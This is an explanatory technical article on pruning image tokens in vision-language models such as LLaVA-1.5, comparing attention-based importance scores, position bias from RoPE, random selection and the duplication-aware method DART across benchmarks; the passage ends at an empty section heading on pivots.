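# Coverage and diversity versus importance scores in selecting image tokens for vision-language models

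## What are image tokens, and how does a pruning method choose among them?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. Most consist of a language model with an image reader attached. The reader cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that the language model can process as it processes a word. These vectors are the image tokens. One image yields hundreds or thousands of them, usually far more than the number of tokens in the question, and each one adds to the computation needed to produce the answer.

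Token pruning removes some image tokens before or during the language model's computation. Most methods need no retraining. On common benchmarks, a model can lose half of its image tokens and answer about as well as before. Deciding which tokens to keep becomes hard when the budget, the number of tokens kept, is small. Many methods score each token's importance and keep the highest-scoring tokens. Others look for tokens that differ from one another, or that together represent the whole image. The central question is which approach is better.

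### From one image to 576 tokens

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open three-part model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The model is old, but *ACPruner* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *AgilePruner* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2026) still test on it, which keeps their results comparable with earlier work.

An image first enters the vision encoder, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors pass through 24 layers, each of which mixes information between them. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image tokens from the second-to-last layer, so each token contains information from other parts of the image as well as its own patch.

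The second part, the projector, is a small two-layer network. It converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words (5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes) and leaves the number of tokens at 576. The language model, Vicuna, then receives the system prompt (a fixed opening text), the image tokens and the user's question, in that order. Information flows only forwards along this sequence, so the question tokens can draw on the image tokens but not the reverse.

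LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA, 2024), the successor to LLaVA designed to read finer detail, accepts images of up to 672 × 672 pixels. It splits an image of that size into four tiles, adds a reduced copy of the whole, and encodes all five separately, which gives 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens. *VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the text at between a few dozen and just over a hundred tokens.

Every image token passes through every layer of the language model. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *[CLS] Attention is All You Need for Training-Free Visual Token Pruning*, estimate the cost of one layer for *n* image tokens as

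8*nd*² + 4*n*²*d* + 6*ndm*

arithmetic operations, where *d* is the length of a token's vector and *m* is the width of the network that processes each token on its own. The middle term comes from comparing every token with every other and grows with the square of *n*. It is smaller than its reputation: with the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna (*d* = 4,096, *m* = 11,008) it makes up about 2% of the work at 576 tokens and 10% at 2,880. The rest grows in direct proportion to *n*. Removing 90% of the image tokens before the language model therefore removes slightly more than 90% of the arithmetic that the image causes.

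Pruning reduces running time less than it reduces the number of operations. When Zhang and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5-7B from 576 image tokens to 29, the operations fell from 8.02 trillion to 0.76 trillion, but GPU time fell only from 107 to 77 milliseconds. Pruning saves more time when there are more tokens to begin with. On LLaVA-NeXT, a cut from 2,880 tokens to 145 reduced GPU time from 313 to 78 milliseconds.

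### Attention and similarity

Almost every pruning rule uses attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token it can draw on, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Token *i* then receives the weighted average of those tokens' values. The weight on token *j*'s value is the attention from *i* to *j*. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called "heads", and pruning methods usually average the attention over them.

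Cosine similarity compares two tokens by dividing the dot product of their vectors by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the pruning literature, duplication means high similarity between two image tokens.

In this example, a photograph of a dog and a ball on a beach is reduced to four tokens of two numbers each. To keep the arithmetic short, the keys equal the token vectors, and the query, already divided by the square root, is (0.4, 0.2).

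| Token | Patch | Vector | Query × key | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog's left cheek | (4, 3) | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| B | dog's right cheek | (3, 4) | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| C | ball | (4, −3) | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| D | sand | (−3, 4) | −0.4 | 0.03 |

For A the dot product is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The softmax raises *e* to each of the four dot products, giving 9.03, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.67, and divides each result by their sum, 19.8. All four vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity of A and B, the two cheeks, is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, which makes them near-duplicates. The similarity of A and C, the ball, is only (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. Neither the softmax score nor the cosine similarity measures how much the answer would change if a token were missing.

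### Two importance scores

FastV, the method of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, reads its score off the language model. Its starting point was a measurement on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first two of the language model's 32 layers, an image token receives on average half as much attention as a token of the system prompt. In the later layers it receives 0.21% as much. Chen and colleagues concluded that the language model gathers most of what it needs from the image early on, and that many image tokens could go after that. In the usual setting FastV proceeds as follows:

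1. Run all tokens through the first two layers.
2. For each image token, compute the average attention it receives at layer 2.
3. Rank the image tokens by this number and delete the lowest *R* per cent.
4. Run the remaining 30 layers on what is left.

Accounts of step 2 differ. The FastV paper defines the score as the average attention an image token receives from all other tokens. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the attention from the last input token, which comes after the question and can draw on both the question and the image. Scores of this kind are usually called text-to-image attention.

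LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 69.8 on four benchmarks with all its image tokens and 69.7 with half of them deleted, which reduced computation to 55% of the original. It averaged 67.1 with 75% deleted and 55.2 with 90% deleted. The loss at 90% varied by benchmark. The score on Nocaps, which tests image captioning, fell from 99.8 to 72.1, while accuracy on the question-answering benchmark A-OKVQA fell only from 76.7 to 70.1.

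The other common score comes from the vision encoder. Besides its 576 patch vectors, CLIP produces a [CLS] token, a vector that serves as a summary of the image. FasterVLM, by Zhang and colleagues, scores each patch by the attention it receives from this token. In the encoder's second-to-last layer, the method compares the [CLS] token's query with the keys of the 576 patches and applies the softmax to obtain 576 scores. Only the patches with the highest scores go on to the projector and the language model. VisionZip, by Yang and colleagues, selects patches in the same way, then averages the remaining ones, by similarity, into a few additional tokens. For encoders without a [CLS] token, such as SigLIP, VisionZip uses the average attention that a patch receives from all the others.

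Selecting tokens by [CLS] attention keeps the same ones whether the user asks about the dog or the sand, whereas FastV's choice can change with the question. But the [CLS] method prunes before the language model, so it saves computation from the model's first layer onwards. It also works with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention that does not output the individual weights FastV needs.

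Zhang and colleagues also count their score's concentration as an advantage. The top 20% of patches receive about 80% of the [CLS] attention, compared with a little over 60% of the attention from the last input token. But a score can be concentrated on the wrong patches, so their benchmark results are better evidence. With 58 of 576 tokens, FasterVLM kept 94.2% of the unpruned model's average over ten benchmarks, while FastV kept 88.0%. With 29 tokens, they kept 89.4% and 74.9%, respectively. The choice of importance score therefore matters a good deal at small budgets. However, both methods use their scores in the same way, and the objection to that use applies however good the score is.

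### Ranking tokens and choosing a set

FastV and FasterVLM both use top-*k* ranking, which keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores. Li and colleagues describe this rule as maximising the sum of the kept tokens' separate scores. A token's score does not depend on which other tokens the method keeps.

With a budget of two tokens, top-*k* ranking keeps A and B from the beach photograph, so the language model receives two tokens showing the dog and none showing the ball. Duplicates tend to rank close together because a token's key is a fixed function of its vector, so two tokens with nearly the same vector have nearly the same key and receive nearly the same attention.

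Suppose a method keeps A and C instead. The pair still represents the dog, since A has a similarity of 0.96 to B, and it also represents the ball. One measure of coverage is the average similarity between each of the four original tokens and its closest kept token. This average is 0.64 for A and B, and 0.74 for A and C. The sand is covered slightly less well, because it was closer to B than to either A or C. A ranking by attention would not make this swap, because it lowers the kept pair's total attention from 0.83 to 0.60.

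Information theory gives a stricter version of the argument. *FP-Prune* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's value as its information gain, which is how much more information about the image the set holds with the token than without it. Its simplified statistical model treats each token as a noisy measurement of a common source. Under this model, a set of tokens with normalised vectors *U* retains ½ log det(*I* + *UU*ᵀ/σ²), where σ² is the amount of noise and *I* is the identity matrix. For the beach photograph with σ² = 1, any single token provides 0.5 bits. Once A is in the set, B would add 0.31 bits and C would add 0.49. A token's value therefore depends on which other tokens are in the set, and a list of fixed scores cannot express this. The model does not account for what the tokens depict or what the user asks, however, so it favours C even when the question is about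 the dog's right cheek and B would be more useful.

Real images show the same pattern. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers hand-picked the prompt words that named the target object and scored the image tokens by their relation to those words. Top-*k* selection still chose tokens clustered around a few peaks and missed the wider context. The paper shows this on example images and doesn't report how often it happens, but the test shows that ranking can cause the problem even when the score is not at fault.

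Li and colleagues compare the task to placing a limited number of security guards. Posting them all at the most dangerous spots leaves the rest of the site unwatched, and spacing them evenly ignores the danger. It is better to place each guard according to how much they can see given where the others stand. Pruning 576 tokens to 64 can be done in about 10⁸⁶ ways, and finding the best one would require running the language model on each. As *AnchorPrune* (2026) notes, pruning methods therefore use stand-in criteria, such as importance, relevance to the question, or diversity, meaning how different the kept tokens are from one another.

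The best-known methods that prioritize diversity are DART, which drops tokens that closely resemble a few reference tokens, and DivPrune, which keeps a set of tokens as different from one another as it can find. Both often match or beat attention-based ranking. Random selection, which uses no score, also does so in some comparisons. These results don't prove that representing the whole image is the right goal. A set can be diverse without being representative. In the beach example, C and D are the two least similar tokens, and a method that kept only those two would lose the dog.

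### How researchers measure the loss

Pruning papers usually compare the full and pruned models on the same benchmarks. The table describes six that recur across papers and gives the scores Zhang and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B with all image tokens and with no image.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Questions | 576 tokens | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | whether a named object is in the picture (yes or no) | 8,910 | 85.9 | 47.2 |
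| GQA | objects in a scene, their attributes and relations (short answer) | 12,578 | 61.9 | 37.4 |
| TextVQA | questions that turn on text in the picture, such as signs and packaging | 5,000 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| ScienceQA | science questions with an illustration (multiple choice) | 2,017 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| MME | presence, number, position and colour of objects, text, landmarks (yes or no) | 2,374 | 1,506 | 719 |
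| MMBench | twenty kinds of perception and reasoning task (multiple choice) | 4,377 | 64.7 | 20.0 |

ChartQA, a seventh benchmark, asks about charts, and an answer may depend on the label of a single bar. The benchmarks differ in which tokens need to be kept. The object in a POPE question may be anywhere in the image, including a corner that attracts no attention, so it helps to keep tokens from all over the image. A TextVQA answer can depend on the few patches that contain the letters. ScienceQA hardly tests the image, because the model still reaches 91% of its normal score without it.

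Papers summarize such results with a relative score, calculated by dividing the pruned model's result on each benchmark by the unpruned model's and averaging the percentages. For instance, VisionZip with 64 tokens scores 77.0 on POPE, which is 89.6% of the unpruned model's 85.9. It reaches 99.3% on ScienceQA and 101.9% on MM-Vet, a small test of mixed skills. Its average over the eleven benchmarks that Yang and colleagues use is 94.0%.

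Relative scores from different papers are hard to compare. Li and colleagues list the same raw results for VisionZip at 64 tokens, but they average over a different selection of nine benchmarks and get 95.2%. A one-point gap between two methods can therefore come from the choice of benchmarks alone. Raw results also differ between papers. For FastV at 64 tokens on POPE, Yang and colleagues report 48.0 and Wen and colleagues report 58.6.

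Even with no image, LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps a relative score of 56.5% on the ten benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues, through guessing and general knowledge, so the image contributes only the remaining 43.5 points. FasterVLM keeps 94.2% with 58 tokens, which is a loss of about 6% of the full score but about 13% of what the image had added.

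## Why can random selection beat attention scores?

FastV's importance score did worse than random selection in tests by Wen and colleagues, although random selection uses no information about the image or the question and should be easy for a working importance score to beat. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight benchmarks with 144 of its 576 image tokens and again with 64. Random selection's relative score was 5 points higher than FastV's with 144 tokens and 11 points higher with 64.

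The experiment included four other rules. Window FastV divides the 24 × 24 grid of patches into windows and keeps the top-scoring tokens within each, so the kept tokens spread over the image. Reverse FastV keeps the tokens with the lowest scores. Pooling leaves one token for each square of patches, which gives 144 tokens with 2 × 2 squares and 64 with 3 × 3 squares. SparseVLM scores image tokens by the attention they receive from the question words most closely related to the image, and prunes at several layers instead of one.

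| Rule | 144 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Window FastV | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Reverse FastV | 70.8% | 61.8% |

These results don't report how much scores vary across repeated random draws, so the two-point gaps among the top four rules at 64 tokens are weak evidence of a real difference. FastV's deficit is much larger and needs an explanation.

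### Why attention favours the bottom of the image

The language model receives the patches row by row, from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right. Wen and colleagues counted which tokens FastV kept over 8,910 POPE samples. Tokens late in the sequence, from the bottom of the image, received much more attention and survived far more often. In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) found the same bias in a model that joins a SigLIP encoder to the language model Llama 2. When they deleted 75% of the image tokens after the third layer, the average surviving token lay 80.7% of the way down the image. Tokens spread evenly over the image would average 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter would average 87.5%.

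The usual explanation is rotary position embedding (RoPE), the technique by which many language models take account of word order. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pathak and Han (2026), in *ASAP*, write the dot product of a query at position *m* with a key at position *n* as

*x*ₘᵀ *W*_qᵀ *R*(*m* − *n*) *W*_k *x*ₙ

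where *x*ₘ and *x*ₙ are the two tokens' vectors, *W*_q and *W*_k are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys, and *R* is the rotation. Only the distance between the tokens matters. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, so over a short distance they stay nearly aligned and their contributions add up, while over a long distance they drift apart and partly cancel. Attention therefore tends to fall with distance. That suits text, where nearby words usually matter more. But the question comes after the image, and the top-left patch of LLaVA-1.5 is 575 positions further from it than the bottom-right patch. In one of Pathak and Han's examples, the user asks how many cars are in a car park. FastV keeps the bottom of the picture, and the model misses the third car in the distance.

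Ranking tokens by attention makes the bias toward later positions worse. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted the curve *μe*^(*σx*) to the attention at each position, with *x* running from 0 at the first image token to 1 at the last. They fitted a curve of the same form to how often FastV kept each position. On POPE, *σ* was 0.96 for attention and 2.73 for selection. By these curves, the last token gets about 2.6 times as much attention as the first, but FastV keeps it about 15 times as often. The gap widens because a modest advantage in average score is enough to put a token above the cut-off most of the time.

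Blank space adds to the problem. LLaVA-1.5 pads non-square images with uniform borders, and Zhao and colleagues found that these empty patches attract unusually high attention. In one of their examples, which asks about a ruler, SparseVLM kept padding near the bottom and dropped the patches containing the digits 2, 3 and 4.

The favoured tokens aren't the most useful ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, kept only one quarter of the sequence at a time and measured the results on GQA, TextVQA, POPE and MME. In the early layers, tokens from the middle of the image gave better answers than tokens from the bottom, although the bottom received the most attention. The difference faded after about the tenth layer, along with the bias. Endo and colleagues likewise found that FastV's choices improve when it prunes later, but every layer of delay gives up some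 of the saving. (In still deeper layers, existing methods fail to beat random selection for another reason, according to *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025): the image tokens there have almost no answer information left.)

FastV could still score well on many benchmarks. Endo and colleagues found that deleting 75% of the tokens after layer 3 lowered performance by 0.1% on VSR, a test of spatial relations, 4.8% on POPE and 7.7% on GQA. Performance fell by 42% on TextVQA and 89% on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects. Other papers report smaller losses on TextVQA partly because their prompts include text extracted by a separate character-recognition program.

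Endo and colleagues tested whether the first three layers had already passed information from the top of the image to the tokens at the bottom. They removed the same tokens before the language model, so that no such transfer could occur, and benchmark scores barely changed. The model could answer most of the questions from a strip at the bottom of the image, although on most benchmarks it did much worse with no image at all.

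### What the variants show

Window FastV uses FastV's scores and changes only where in the image the kept tokens can come from. With 64 tokens kept, this recovers 9.0 of the 10.9 points by which FastV trails random selection, and with 144 it recovers 3.4 of 5.2. Poor spatial coverage therefore explains most of the gap between FastV and random selection, though Window FastV still scores 12.8 points below the unpruned model at 64 tokens.

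Window FastV also picks the most-attended tokens in each neighbourhood, but this brings no visible benefit over random selection. At 64 tokens, it trails random selection by 1.9 points. About three quarters of that gap comes from MMBench-CN, the Chinese version of MMBench, where it scores 41.2 against 48.1. On the other seven benchmarks the two methods are nearly tied, averaging 89.5% and 90.0%.

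Reverse FastV suggests that the scores contain some information, because keeping the lowest-scoring tokens does more harm than keeping the highest. The relative score falls to 61.8%, and with 64 tokens Reverse FastV scores below LLaVA-1.5-7B with no image on POPE, TextVQA and ScienceQA (45.2 against 47.2 on POPE). But reversing the scores also reverses the position bias, so the kept tokens are concentrated towards the top of the image, which must account for some of the drop. A reversed version of Window FastV would separate the two effects. Without that test, the evidence that FastV's scores distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a small area is weak.

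A perfectly even spread doesn't guarantee the best result either. A random draw of 64 tokens leaves about 34% of the 3 × 3 squares in the grid empty, whereas pooling represents all of them, yet pooling beats random selection only at 144 tokens. The gaps in a random selection fall in different places for each image, so no part of the picture is consistently missing.

### Does attention win once the bias is gone?

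Endo and colleagues corrected FastV by leaving RoPE out when computing the scores, while the model still used it. They compared this version with a regular grid that keeps every second patch in each direction, and with a combination of corrected attention and a sparser grid. The table gives average scores for pruning after layer 3.

| Rule | Locating objects | Open-ended questions | Closed questions |
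|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 5.9 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
| FastV scored without RoPE | 16.7 | 59.0 | 64.7 |
| Regular grid | 28.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| Corrected attention plus grid | 27.2 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

The correction nearly triples the score for locating objects, but corrected attention only ties with the grid on questions and remains far behind it on location. With pruning after layer 8, corrected attention beats the grid on open-ended questions, 61.4 to 59.3, but still trails it on location, 27.3 to 30.3. Combining the two at that layer gives the best score on every measure, including 35.6 on location, but saves slightly less computation. The full method, FEATHER, applies the combination after layer 8 and prunes again after layer 16 by corrected attention alone. This leaves only 3.3% of the image tokens for the second half of the model, and the location score falls by 26%.

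On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues removed the bias by giving all image tokens the same position when computing the scores. This improved results on every benchmark they tested, but the corrected scores still did worse than random selection on some, especially POPE. They attribute part of the remaining gap to the language model's attention being spread so evenly that small differences decide the ranking. In the same comparison, selection by [CLS] attention, which doesn't depend on an image token's distance from the question, did best on every benchmark. Random selection's advantage over early text-to-image attention therefore doesn't extend to every importance score.

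Zhao and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by dividing each token's attention by the fitted curve and setting the scores of padding to zero. With 128 tokens, this raised FastV's average over ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 62.5, compared with 63.1 for the unpruned model, and raised its POPE score from 72.0 to 83.1. This comparison did not include random selection, but the corrected version probably beats it on POPE. In Wen and colleagues' test with 144 tokens, random selection scored 79.4 on POPE, while uncorrected FastV scored 71.8, almost the same as in Zhao and colleagues' test.

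Correcting for position raised FastV's average across VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA from 62.0 to 64.0, and removing padding instead raised it to 64.2. Doing both raised it to 64.6, so the two gains overlap heavily.

When Zhao and colleagues divided by the raw average attention at each position instead of a smooth curve, the ten-benchmark average hardly changed (59.8). They attribute this to noise in the averages. Another possible reason is that photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, so the raw average also contains a useful preference for the middle, which the division removes. When they scored tokens without RoPE, the average was 58.4, slightly worse than plain FastV, with gains on four benchmarks and losses on six. This conflicts with the improvement Endo and colleagues found in a different model, so removing RoPE from the score does not reliably help.

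Other corrections change the source of the score or the way the bias is estimated. Pathak and Han let earlier image tokens draw on later ones and score each token by its relation to all the others. With about 128 tokens, this raised FastV's TextVQA result from 53.05 to 56.28. *D2Pruner* (2025) measures the model's attention when the image has no meaningful content and uses the result to adjust later scores. *RoRA* (2026) also adjusts scores for bias, but estimates the bias from calibration images with the prompt "Please describe the image."

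### What random selection misses

When random selection keeps 64 of 576 tokens, it drops each patch with probability 8/9, so the chance that it drops every patch of an object covering *s* patches is close to (8/9)^*s*. With 144 tokens kept, the chance is close to (3/4)^*s*. The exact figures are slightly lower because the draw cannot pick the same token twice.

| Size of object | Missed entirely, 144 tokens | Missed entirely, 64 tokens |
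|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 75% | 89% |
| 10 patches | 6% | 31% |
| 30 patches | under 0.1% | 3% |

Random selection will almost always keep at least one patch of a dog that fills a twentieth of the picture, or about 30 patches, but it will usually miss a single digit on a sign. The object's location doesn't affect these odds, whereas a rule that keeps only the bottom rows can miss an object of any size at the top. The actual loss is somewhat smaller than these odds suggest, because a neighbouring token may contain some of the missing information.

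The benchmark results fit this pattern. The next table shows how much of the image's contribution remains with 64 tokens, calculated as the pruned model's gain over the no-image score divided by the unpruned model's gain over the same score. It combines Wen and colleagues' results with the no-image scores given earlier.

| Rule | GQA | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 60% | 40% |
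| Window FastV | 75% | 66% | 38% |
| FastV | 36% | 29% | 38% |
| SparseVLM | 62% | 72% | 62% |

Random selection keeps most of the accuracy that the image adds on GQA, but much less on TextVQA, where questions depend on reading text in the image. FastV does much worse than random selection on GQA and POPE but about as well on TextVQA, where it leads 53.6 to 51.7 with 144 tokens. SparseVLM clearly beats random selection on both POPE and TextVQA. Attention guided by the question can find small details that random selection would miss, but FastV's bias cancels much of that advantage.

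### Locating objects

In RefCOCO, the model reads a description of an object and must draw a box around it. The answer counts as correct if the area shared by the drawn box and the true box is more than half of the area they cover together. Wen and colleagues tested several methods with 128 image tokens on eight sets of such questions. Average accuracy was 57.8 for the unpruned model, 23.2 for random selection, 22.7 for pooling, 20.2 for Window FastV, 18.8 for FastV and 4.8 for SparseVLM. Their paper labels the pruned averages as percentages of the unpruned model's performance, but they are plain accuracies, so random selection keeps about 40% of the full accuracy and FastV about 33%. The individual scores are all close to multiples of 1/101, which suggests that each set had only about a hundred questions. The order of the four best methods is therefore uncertain, but the large drop in accuracy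 after pruning is clear.

With 128 tokens, random selection would miss a 30-patch object altogether in only about one in 2,000 images, so missed objects cannot explain the poor accuracy at drawing boxes. To draw a box, the model needs tokens from the object's edges and must know where in the image each kept token came from. Some pruning methods number the kept tokens consecutively, so a patch from the middle of the image may receive the position of one near the top. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this renumbering in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*. When they kept a random half of LLaVA-1.5's tokens and renumbered them, accuracy on RefCOCO fell to 17.6% of the unpruned level. With the original numbers restored, it was 80.3% of that level.

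The language model depends on these numbers because the vectors contain little information about position. Chien and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover a patch's position from its vector. Its accuracy fell from 98% after the first layer of the vision encoder to under 3% at the layer LLaVA uses.

With the original numbers restored, the best rule depended on the model. The table shows RefCOCO accuracy with half of the tokens kept, as a percentage of accuracy without pruning.

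| Rule | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] attention | 92.2% | 79.4% | 57.0% |
| Text-to-image attention | 68.9% | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| Regular spacing | 85.1% | 67.2% | 91.5% |
| Random | 80.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |

Random selection is the only rule that stays above 80% in all three models, though it is the best in only one. *Where and How to Prune* (2026), a study of models that operate computer interfaces, offers a reason. RoPE gives the model only the distances between tokens, so it must infer each token's location from the other tokens that remain. Random selection leaves these reference points all over the image, while keeping a tight cluster leaves few.

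The choice of tokens matters more when fewer are kept. In *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept 128 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scores 55.0 on their RefCOCO test without pruning. When the kept tokens retained their original position numbers, FastV scored 7.1 and the diversity-based DivPrune scored 38.6. With consecutive position numbers, they scored 1.0 and 4.2, so testing only that way would have hidden most of the difference between the two methods.

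However, keeping the original numbers leaves the image tokens further from the question, so they receive less attention, and DivPrune's score on the perception part of MME fell from 1,364 to 1,146. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by using the original numbers only in layers 7 to 21, where they matter most for location, and consecutive numbers in the other layers. DivPrune then scored 40.1 on RefCOCO and 1,414 on MME.

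## How does DART remove duplicate tokens, and what did its experiments show?

Random selection has no position bias, but it can select many near-identical tokens, such as patches of the same wall. In *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced DART (Duplication-Aware Reduction of Tokens) to avoid this duplication. They reasoned that when several tokens are nearly the same, the model needs only one of them. Top-*k* ranking can't account for duplicates, because a token's score doesn't depend on which other tokens the method keeps.

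### The procedure

Like FastV, DART prunes once, inside the language model, after the second layer:

1. Run all tokens through the first two layers.
2. Choose eight pivots, tokens that serve as reference points. Four are image tokens and four are text tokens. In the main experiments, they are the tokens with the largest K-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a token's key.
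3. Compute the cosine similarity between every image token and every pivot.
4. For each pivot, set a threshold *ε* that depends on the budget, and select the image tokens whose similarity to that pivot is no higher than *ε*.
5. Keep the pivots and every token selected in step 4, and run the remaining layers on them.

With 576 image tokens, step 3 takes 4,608 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of image tokens would take 165,600. DART doesn't use attention weights in any step, so it works with FlashAttention.

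To illustrate the rule, we can add a fifth token, E, to the beach photograph. E represents another patch of sand, and its vector is identical to D's.

| Token | Patch | Vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog's left cheek | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| B | dog's right cheek | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| C | ball | (4, −3) | 0.28 | −0.96 |
| D | sand | (−3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| E | sand | (−3, 4) | 0 | 1 |

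Suppose that A is the only pivot and the budget is three tokens. D and E are the least similar to A, so DART keeps A, D and E. The language model then receives two identical sand tokens and nothing of the ball. A, C and D would have been a more diverse choice, but DART doesn't maximize diversity directly. It compares image tokens only with pivots and never compares D with E, so it keeps two identical tokens when they lie far from every pivot.

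Adding a pivot doesn't always solve the problem. With A and D as pivots and a budget of four, each pivot can add one more token. Apart from D itself, the token least similar to A is E, and the token least similar to D is C. DART therefore keeps A, C, D and E, even though one of the added tokens is an exact copy of a pivot. This happens because step 5 combines the selections of all the pivots, so DART drops a token only if its similarity to every pivot exceeds the threshold.

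Descriptions of the rule differ on this point. *TRIM-ReID* (2026), which adapts DART to recognizing the same object in different images, also gives each pivot its own threshold and retained set. *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (2025) instead describes DART as adding tokens step by step, each time choosing those least similar to the tokens already selected, but the equations in the DART paper contain no such step. With A as the pivot, the step-by-step procedure would add D, skip E because it duplicates D, and add the ball next.

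### Results on LLaVA models

Wen and colleagues tested DART on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three budgets and ten benchmarks. The table gives relative scores for DART and five other methods. PDrop removes tokens in several stages, and MustDrop merges neighbouring tokens and uses the text to guide pruning.

| Method | 192 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 91.2% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| SparseVLM | 96.3% | 93.8% | 84.6% |
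| PDrop | 96.7% | 95.1% | 78.1% |
| MustDrop | 97.2% | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| FiCoCo-V | 96.1% | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| DART | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |

DART has the best average at each token budget. At 64 tokens, it leads FiCoCo-V by 2.2 points, or by 2.5 on the nine benchmarks where both methods have results. On POPE, however, a different method beats it at each budget: SparseVLM at 192 tokens (83.6 to 82.8), PDrop at 128 (82.3 to 80.1) and FiCoCo-V at 64 (76.0 to 73.9).

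DART's 16-point lead over FastV at 64 tokens is weak evidence that removing duplicates helps, because random selection led FastV by 11 points in a separate test by the same group. DART's main results don't include random selection, but the two sets of experiments share some benchmarks, and SparseVLM's results on the three below match to the nearest percentage point. As before, the table shows how much of the image's contribution to the score remains with 64 tokens.

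| Rule | GQA | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| SparseVLM | 62% | 72% | 62% |
| DART | 76% | 69% | 77% |

DART does no better than random selection on GQA and somewhat better on POPE. On TextVQA, it retains nearly twice as much performance as random selection. A likely reason is that patches with letters on them look unlike most of a photograph, so their similarity to at least one pivot is low and DART favors them, while random selection does not.

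On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, DART kept 320 of 2,880 tokens and averaged 93.9% of the original model's score across ten benchmarks. HiRED, which divides the token budget among parts of the image by [CLS] attention, averaged 91.8%, FasterVLM 89.8% and FastV 86.4%. DART reads text much better than random selection does, but its largest loss was still on OCRBench, a test of reading text, where the score fell from 517 to 406, or 78.5% of the original. On the other nine benchmarks it averaged 95.6%.

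In a smaller test on video, DART kept half of the 2,048 image tokens that Video-LLaVA produces from eight frames. Its average accuracy on three question sets was 58.0%, compared with 57.1% for FastV and 58.2% without pruning. DART loses more accuracy on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V, which already compress several patches into each token.

Wen and colleagues measured speed on POPE using LLaVA-NeXT-7B with the same cut to 320 tokens. The largest speedup is in prefilling, when the model processes the whole input before producing its first word.

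| Method | Total time | Prefilling time | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 36 min 16 s | 22 min 51 s | 86.5 |
| SparseVLM | 23 min 11 s | not reported | 82.3 |
| FastV | 18 min 17 s | 7 min 41 s | 78.3 |
| DART | 18 min 13 s | 7 min 38 s | 84.1 |

DART made prefilling 2.99 times faster and the whole run 1.99 times faster, and cut the memory for stored keys and values from 1,512 to 168 megabytes. FastV finished only four seconds after DART, so compatibility with FlashAttention, one of the paper's main arguments for DART, made almost no difference to running time in this test. DART's advantage over FastV here was accuracy, with a POPE score 5.8 points higher. It led SparseVLM by only 1.8 points but finished about five minutes sooner, because SparseVLM prunes at several layers in turn.

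Pruning at a later layer saves less time but keeps the results closer to those of the unpruned model. On POPE, DART scored slightly higher than the unpruned model when it pruned at layer 10, 15 or 20, and Wen and colleagues link this gain to fewer hallucinations. At layers 15 and 20, removing every image token lowered scores by only 0.1% to 1.6%, so results from deep layers don't show whether a pruning rule is good.

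### How much depends on the pivots?

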